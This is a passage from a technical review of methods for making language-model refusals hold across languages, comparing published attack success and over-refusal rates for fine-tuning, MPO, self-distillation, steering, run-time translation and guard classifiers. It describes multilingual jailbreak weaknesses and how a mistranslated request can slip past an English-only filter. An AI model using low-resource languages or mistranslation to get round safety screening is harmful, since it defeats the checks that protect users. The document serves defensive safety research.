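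| Swahili | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Mandarin (held out) | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Greek (held out) | 5.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese (held out) | 5.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Average | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that both multilingual versions had an attack success rate 71% lower than with English-only training in the six trained languages. According to its published rates, only the better version had a 71% reduction, and that was the average over all nine languages. In the six trained languages, the better version's rate was 67% lower and the other's was 58% lower.

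The improvement from 3.6% to 1.0% amounts to two to three answers in every hundred. The researchers graded each answer 20 times, but tested only 100 requests per language. Repeated grading averages out the grader's inconsistency, but it doesn't reduce the chance variation from which 100 requests were drawn.

The English-only control is also questionable, because training raised its attack success rate in English from 4.7% to 7.0%. Dunca and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the English attacks, but earlier researchers had used the same method successfully in English, so the control may have been a bad training run. It also had one round of adversarial training, compared with six for the multilingual versions.

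The experiment also provides little evidence about low-resource languages. The original model's rates of 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic are surprisingly low, and the researchers warn that their grader, a fine-tuned Llama 2 validated only in English, is inaccurate in both.

The more useful finding is that the model trained with harmless chat examples in English was safer in eight of the nine languages than the one trained with translated examples, and it scored about as well on tests of knowledge. The researchers translated the attacks with Google Translate but, to save money, translated the much larger chat set with the open model SeamlessM4T, which often produced nonsense in the low- and medium-resource languages. A developer who checks the translated attacks carefully but barely checks the ordinary instructions could have the same problem.

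### Fine-tuning on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the largest of the four experiments. They trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the MSafeTemp mix, in which about a tenth of the training signal is refusals, then applied DPO. They trained Apertus on all 2.26 million rows, and Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000. The table shows the models' rates before training and after both stages.

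| Model and test set | Harmful answered, English | Harmful answered, multilingual | Benign refused, English | Benign refused, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, WildGuardMix | 2.2% → 0.1% | 15.1% → 0.8% | 12.9% → 8.9% | 3.1% → 13.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HarmBench | 1.3% → 0.3% | 21.5% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuardMix | 10.7% → 0.2% | 10.5% → 0.8% | 8.9% → 3.0% | 7.4% → 2.6% |
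| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 9.9% → 0.2% | 15.9% → 2.0% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B, WildGuardMix | 5.0% → 0.6% | 10.5% → 0.5% | 34.1% → 7.0% | 12.5% → 8.0% |
| Apertus-8B, HarmBench | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.3% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 6.3% |

Attack success fell steeply everywhere. SFT accounted for most of the drop, and DPO mainly reduced over-refusal. Olmo's multilingual over-refusal on WildGuardMix, for example, rose from 3.1% to 20.2% after SFT, then fell to 13.7% after DPO.

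Training increased over-refusal most in Olmo. Its refusal rate on the benign twins rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian, while its English rate hardly changed. On HarmBench, its multilingual attack success rate fell by about 19 points and its over-refusal rose by about 17, which means that much of the gain came from refusing more requests, harmful or not.

Llama seems to have learned to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the benign twins come from the same process as its training data. On OR-Bench, an outside English test, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Even if a fifth of OR-Bench's prompts deserve a refusal, a developer who looked only at the twins would have missed this change. Apertus's over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%, because it had refused so much to begin with.

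When Neuwinger and colleagues rechecked a sample of the Apertus and Llama answers with another judge and counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared, because the models had mostly hedged or partly refused. They did not recheck Olmo's answers.

### Languages left out of training

The training data covers 44 languages. Sixteen of the HarmBench test languages were held out, including Zulu, Hausa, Welsh, Georgian and Urdu. The table shows average attack success rates on translated HarmBench requests before and after training.

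| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

Rates in the held-out languages ended within about a percentage point of those in the trained ones. Many held-out languages have close relatives in the training data, such as Bosnian (Croatian and Serbian) and Galician (Portuguese and Spanish), so some of this transfer was easy. But Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known relatives.

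The averages hide a weakness in African languages.

| Language | In the training data | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

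After training, Zulu and Hausa were by far the least safe languages for Apertus, and Zulu was the least safe for Llama. Yoruba started out less safe than either for Apertus, but its unsafe response rate fell to 1.2%. This is the study's best evidence that translating into a particular low-resource language can be worth the money, although it rests on a handful of languages.

Olmo's attack success rate quadrupled in Amharic, even though Amharic was in its training data. Its refusals of benign twins there went from 0.6% to 0.0%, so it had not learned to refuse in Amharic at all. Perhaps it had been too incoherent in Amharic to give harmful help, and the general instructions made it more coherent. A developer who looked only at Olmo's average would not have noticed the increase.

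The results were less dramatic on MultiJail, an outside test, where Llama's average rate in the nine languages other than English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained on RefusEU, which covers only European languages, and it gave no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. They don't report how many harmless requests it refused, so it may refuse nearly everything. Otherwise, this would be a striking case of transfer to languages far from the training data.

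### The cost in mathematics

The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before training and after both stages.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 63.3 → 51.4 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 80.2 → 72.4 | 70.2 → 64.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 83.0 → 76.2 | 67.1 → 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 → 68.5 | 72.0 → 63.6 |

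Losses of 7 to 16 points in mathematics would be hard to accept in a product. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that poor general instructions in the training mix caused them, and their other results support this. When they trained base models on the safety data alone, GSM8K scores stayed roughly level or rose in four of five cases. Apertus-v1.5 fell from 67.6 to 66.8 with the safety data alone, but to 58.0 with the full mix. The exception was the older Apertus, which fell from 49.9 to 44.7.

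So the translated attacks probably caused little of the damage. But a base model has no special mathematics training to lose, and the researchers don't report how the safety data alone affects a finished chat model.

### What to credit to translation

Neuwinger and colleagues compared several starting points and mixes, but they report no model trained on an equal amount of English-only safety data. Training in 44 languages may teach a refusal that works in any language, but enough English refusals and benign twins might have produced the same gains in held-out languages. Without the English-only comparison, neither the size of the safety gain nor the rise in Olmo's over-refusal can be attributed to the translations.

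Olmo already refused nearly every harmful HarmBench request in English but still answered 21.5% of the multilingual ones, which suggests that whatever refusal training it had received did not carry over well to other languages. Training on more English attacks would have corrected little in English, but it might still have strengthened refusals enough to carry over to other languages, as English training did for the abliterated Llama 8B in RefusEU.

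### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Training on translated data barely helped low-resource languages in 2024, but in 2026 it helped even languages missing from the data. The contrast is clearest in Urdu. Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on data that included Urdu, and its harmful rate in Urdu fell from 74% to 68%. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on data without Urdu, and its attack success rate in Urdu fell from 22.8% to 1.5%. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap in results.

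**Pretraining.** Llama 2 gave relevant answers to only about a quarter of the requests in low-resource languages, so it had little chance of learning to refuse them. This probably explains much of the difference between high- and low-resource languages in 2024, but not why the 2024 training also worked poorly in English, where the English-only copy still had a harmful rate of 43%.

The small NLLB translation model may have produced poor training data in languages such as Kamba, where training on Kamba alone moved Kamba's own rate from 74% to 75%. The MSafeTemp pipeline used a far larger model to translate and a second model to check the translations. Poor translation can't explain any weak results from the English data, which wasn't translated.

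The type of data is the most likely cause of the weak results in English. In HH-RLHF, the target is whichever answer a person preferred, which need not be a clear refusal. MSafeTemp instead pairs every attack with a refusal that a judge has checked, and it mixes the attacks with many ordinary instructions. The 2024 data covered only safety and ethics, and Shen and colleagues gave this as the reason the following rate hardly improved.

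Benign twins teach a model when to help, so they can't be why attack success fell further in 2026. They may have allowed training on so many refusals without ruining the model. Nobody measured over-refusal in the 2024 experiment, so there is no baseline for comparison.

The 2024 experiment began with a base model, while most of the 2026 results come from models that already refused harmful requests in English. This difference matters less than one might expect. The base version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Aya Red-teaming prompts, and training on the MSafeTemp safety data alone cut this to 0.9%.

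Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted harmful answers. Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to call an answer harmful if the model engaged with the request "on-topic". By that standard, Llama 2-chat gave harmful answers 30% of the time in English. On other sets of requests, Deng and colleagues found a rate of 0.63% for the same model, and Dunca and colleagues found 4.7%. If GPT-4 counted many harmless answers as harmful, the figures may understate how well the training worked.

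Training Llama 2 on MSafeTemp would separate some of these causes, because it would change the data but not the pretraining. If Llama 2 then refused reliably in English but not in Igbo, pretraining would be the main obstacle in low-resource languages after all.

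## Other ways to extend refusals across languages

The experiments so far fine-tuned a model on translated attacks paired with refusals. Other methods train on less data, change the model's activations while it runs, or check its inputs and outputs without changing the model. Nearly all of these methods still need translations, so a developer mostly has to decide at which stage to use them.

### Matching the English reward gap

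A model that refuses well in English already contains a good example of how it should behave in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, turn that example into a training target. For a request x with a safe answer y_w and an unsafe answer y_l, they compute a reward gap:

RG = (1/T_w) × log π(y_w | x) − (1/T_l) × log π(y_l | x)

- π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y.
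- T_w and T_l are the numbers of tokens in the safe and unsafe answers.

They took 100 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and translated them with Google Translate. The table shows the average gap in Llama 3.1 8B and the attack success rate on the same requests.

| Language | Reward gap | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
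| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe answer is about 4.9 times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili and Bengali the two are almost equally likely. MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) trains the model to reproduce the English gap in the other languages:

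L_MPO = (β × RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

- RG_target is the gap in the target language, in the model under training.
- RG_English is the gap for the English version of the same request, in a frozen copy of the original model.
- β is a scaling factor.
- h and h_ref are the two models' activations at the last token of the English request.

The second term keeps the model's English behaviour close to the original. With β at 1 and the averages above, the first term for Swahili starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.34, and falls to zero when the gaps match. If the Swahili gap grew to 3.0, the term would rise to about 2.0. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly.

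Zhao and colleagues trained on the same 100 items in English and six other languages, for a total of 700 pairs. The table compares MPO with two standard methods trained on the same pairs. The first two columns average over English and several other languages, and the last column uses the ten-language mixtures by Yoo and colleagues.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | AdvBench | Mixed-language prompts |
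|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91% | 20.86% | 18.10% |
| SFT | 22.28% | 8.31% | 13.65% |
| DPO | 14.65% | 5.40% | 5.71% |
| MPO | 5.98% | 2.27% | 1.59% |

The last column suggests that training on separate languages also protects against mixtures of them. The gains were smaller on Gemma 2 9B, which started out safer. Its MultiJail average fell from 10.95% to 6.77%.

The English target matters a lot. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead, Llama's MultiJail rate rose to 58.20%. Giving every request the same target of 1.58 helped only a little, so having a separate target for each request seems to be useful. MPO also beat the other methods at each of three levels of translation quality, which makes it attractive for languages with poor machine translation. But it needs unsafe answers in every language, which a translation model may refuse to produce.

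These attack success rates need care because Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a relevant refusal. Taken literally, that rule counts a helpful answer to a harmless question as a successful attack, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts harmless or mostly harmless. A model that answered exactly those 45 and refused the rest would score 14.3%, close to Llama's English rate of 14.60% before training. MPO lowered Llama's rate to 2.22%. The match could be a coincidence, but some of the gain may come from refusing questions that the model should answer. The model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and conversation barely changed, but none of those tests targets over-refusal.

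### Self-distillation

Multilingual self-distillation (MSD) is the method by Qin and colleagues that needs translated requests but no answers. The teacher is the copy of the model that also gets the English request and an instruction to reason in English. Training pulls the next-token probabilities of the other copy, the student, towards the teacher's:

L_MSD = (1/T) × Σ w_t × KL(student_t ‖ teacher_t), summed over t = 1 … T

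- student_t and teacher_t are the probabilities that each copy gives to every possible next token at position t.
- KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.
- w_t is the weight of position t.

The weight is high where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability. For example, if the teacher's confidence score is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight before rescaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student gives it a probability of 0.95 instead, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the few words where an answer turns into a refusal or into compliance.

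The text can come from the student (on-policy) or from the teacher (off-policy). Both versions worked, and the weights improved each of them modestly.

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in all ten MultiJail languages. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B, including their reruns of MPO and steering (covered below). The last column shows accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge.

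| Method | MultiJail average | Swahili (held out) | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21% | 69.52% | 48.17 |
| SFT | 8.48% | 50.79% | 17.65 |
| DPO | 8.44% | 53.33% | 41.53 |
| MPO | 11.84% | 14.92% | 47.87 |
| Steering (PolyRefuse) | 22.35% | 67.30% | 44.01 |
| MSD, on-policy | 2.03% | 4.13% | 48.16 |

MSD did best by a wide margin and left general knowledge intact. This margin may overstate MSD's advantage, because the SFT run lost nearly two thirds of its knowledge score, far more than Llama 3.1 lost with SFT in the MSafeTemp experiments. A better-tuned SFT run might have done better.

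The attack success rates here count invalid answers as well as unsafe ones, so a model that writes a language badly can have a high rate even if few of its answers are unsafe. Off-policy MSD lowered Qwen3-8B's Swahili rate from 94.92% to 63.81%. After training, only 6.67% of the answers were unsafe, and the other 57.14% were invalid, which refusal training won't fix.

Qin and colleagues estimate that generating paired answers with GPT-4o for a method such as DPO or MPO cost $1,200. MSD doesn't need these answers, but it still needs multilingual requests, which the researchers took from XSafety, an existing set. A developer starting from an English attack set would have to translate it, and they warn that poor translations can weaken the training.

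They also tried showing the teacher a written refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction. Llama's MMMLU score then fell from 48.17 to 18.58, perhaps because the student learned a shortcut to refusing. The general tests again don't target over-refusal, and a training set of unsafe requests gives the student little training in being helpful.

### Steering the model as it runs

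Steering requires no training. The developer adds the refusal direction to the model's activations while it answers. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so customers of a commercial service can't.

The developer can compute a direction from English prompts alone, but still needs translated prompts to test how strongly to apply it. Wang and colleagues used 32 harmful prompts per language to choose the best direction and 572 to test it.

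The published results conflict. In Ivanova's experiment, adding the English direction more than halved Qwen2.5-14B's compliance in Tajik. In reruns by Qin and colleagues, steering made Llama 3 8B slightly worse on MultiJail and raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 21.68% to 23.53%. They argue that such methods generalize poorly across datasets. Steering strength could also explain the conflict, since weak steering has no effect and strong steering makes the model refuse harmless requests.

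Steering by a fixed amount affects every message, including harmless ones such as a request for a recipe. A more careful design would add the steering direction only when a prompt's score passes a cut-off for its language. Aziz and colleagues could often set this cut-off with one or two examples. Until someone measures how often such a system refuses harmless requests in many languages, steering looks more like a temporary fix for newly discovered gaps than a replacement for training.

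### Translating at run time

A developer can translate the user's message into English, let the model answer in English and translate the answer back, instead of teaching the model to reason in English. This needs no new refusal data, and any improvement to the English refusals applies to every language the translator covers.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tried this with EuroLLM-9B as the translator, on 50 everyday prompts per language. For their 8B models, answers in low-resource languages were more fluent and correct when translated than when the model wrote in the language directly. Even the original Llama 3.1 8B did better this way. Translation made little difference for the 70B models. The comparison measured fluency and correctness, not how many attacks would succeed.

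The main drawback for the user is delay. Suppose the translator writes 50 tokens a second. A 100-token question adds two seconds before the model can start, and a 400-token answer adds eight more if the translator waits for the full answer. Translating only the question, so that an English-language filter can screen it, avoids the longer wait.

Screening is more vulnerable to mistranslation, however. If a Bengali question about hot-wiring a car is mistranslated into English as one about warming up a car, a model that answers the English version gives useless but harmless advice. If the English version goes only to the filter, the filter passes it, and the model may then answer the original Bengali question and explain how to steal the car. Translation also tends to be worst in low-resource languages, where refusals are often weakest.

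### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier such as CREST runs alongside the chat model, so the developer can block whatever the classifier labels unsafe. One guard can protect several chat models, and the developer can replace it without retraining any of them.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the multilingual data for both comes substantially from machine translation of English safety data. A developer who adopts either one to avoid translating attacks therefore still depends on someone else's translations, including any errors in them.

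Smaller guards have the same dependence. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, MLJailDe, on 1,239 jailbreak prompts and 2,232 harmless ones in 11 languages. They had a language model translate each English prompt into each language three times and translate the results back, then kept the versions that preserved the meaning and still worked. MLJailDe reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages outside its training data. It looks for jailbreak prompts, so these scores don't show whether it would catch a plain harmful question in Zulu.

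Independent tests are less encouraging. Sabadin and colleagues tested five moderation systems, including two current multilingual guards. The more capable systems separated harmful messages from similar harmless ones better in nine of the 11 languages, but they stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in Latin letters. This widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. The test used posts rather than chatbot requests, so the pattern could differ for attacks.

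Guards also disagree more in languages with fewer resources. Neuwinger and colleagues compared the harm labels that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B and Llama Guard 4 gave to the same answers, and found a kappa of 0.53 in English, 0.40 in high-resource languages, 0.35 in mid-resource ones and 0.31 in low-resource ones. At least one of the two guards must make more mistakes in the languages with fewer resources, but it isn't clear from these figures which one.

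False alarms add up quickly because most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a guard catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 1,998 harmless messages, about 22 for every harmful one it caught. If the false-alarm rate were 6% in Swahili and 2% in English, Swahili speakers would have harmless messages blocked three times as often, and an average over all users would mostly hide the difference.

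### One side-by-side comparison

Neuwinger and colleagues ran the only published test that compares MPO, RefusEU and MSafeTemp. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail and had GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judge all the answers. The last two columns give their results on harmless requests, first on MSafeTemp's benign twins in languages other than English and then on OR-Bench, which is in English.

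| Version | Attacks, English | Attacks, nine other languages | Benign twins refused | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.6% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| MSafeTemp, SFT | 0.3% | 1.2% | 14.1% | 35.7% |
| MSafeTemp, SFT and DPO | 0.0% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 24.8% |
| MPO | 1.6% | 3.9% | no figure | no figure |
| RefusEU | 0.0% | 0.0% | no figure | no figure |

RefusEU does best on attack success, but its training rewarded only refusals, so it may also refuse many harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that their 8B models' scores on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test in many languages, stayed within about a third of a point on average. That rules out broad damage, but it reveals little about over-refusal, because multiple-choice questions about history or physics give a model little reason to refuse. It's also unclear which of their training runs the tested version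 resembles, because their runs started from abliterated models, while Neuwinger and colleagues describe the tested version as trained from the standard Llama.

The difference between MPO and the untreated model is about 17 answers out of 2,835, which could be chance. In its own paper, MPO cut the MultiJail rate from 31.91% to 5.98%, and different counting rules probably explain much of the discrepancy. The untreated model's rate was about ten times higher under the MPO paper's rule, which suggests that many of the answers counted there as successful attacks were irrelevant or harmless. MPO may have turned those into refusals, which wouldn't lower the rate under a judge that counts only harmful content.

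Using a single judge is another problem. GPT-OSS-120B, a model closely related to the judge, labelled the answers used for MSafeTemp's DPO stage, so that version learned to avoid roughly what the judge labels harmful. The MPO and RefusEU versions did not have this advantage. Neuwinger and colleagues checked their judge against two others, but on different test sets and without the MPO and RefusEU versions.

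The comparison therefore doesn't establish that RefusEU is better than MSafeTemp or that MPO is worse. The MPO and RefusEU versions are both public, so anyone could run them on the benign twins to get the missing results.

### When each method fits

Several of these methods can be combined. For example, a developer might put a guard in front of a model while preparing a training run, then keep it afterwards for the languages where refusals are still weak. The table lists what each method needs and the check most likely to expose a failure.

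| Method | Multilingual data it needs | When it fits | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on translated refusals | Attacks with refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers | The developer can retrain the model and wants to cover many languages | Over-refusal outside the training templates; mathematics |
| MPO | About 100 requests per language, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | English refusals are strong but translations are rough | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
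| Self-distillation | Translated requests only | The model understands the language, and good answers in it are expensive | Over-refusal; invalid answers |
| Steering | A small set of harmful and harmless test prompts | A gap needs a quick fix and the developer runs the model | Ordinary requests; the language of the reply |
| Translation at run time | None for training, but a good translator for every message | A small model writes the language badly | Delay; harm lost in translation |
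| Guard classifier | Labelled examples, usually translated already by the guard's maker | The developer can't retrain the model, or has several to protect | False alarms and misses in each language |
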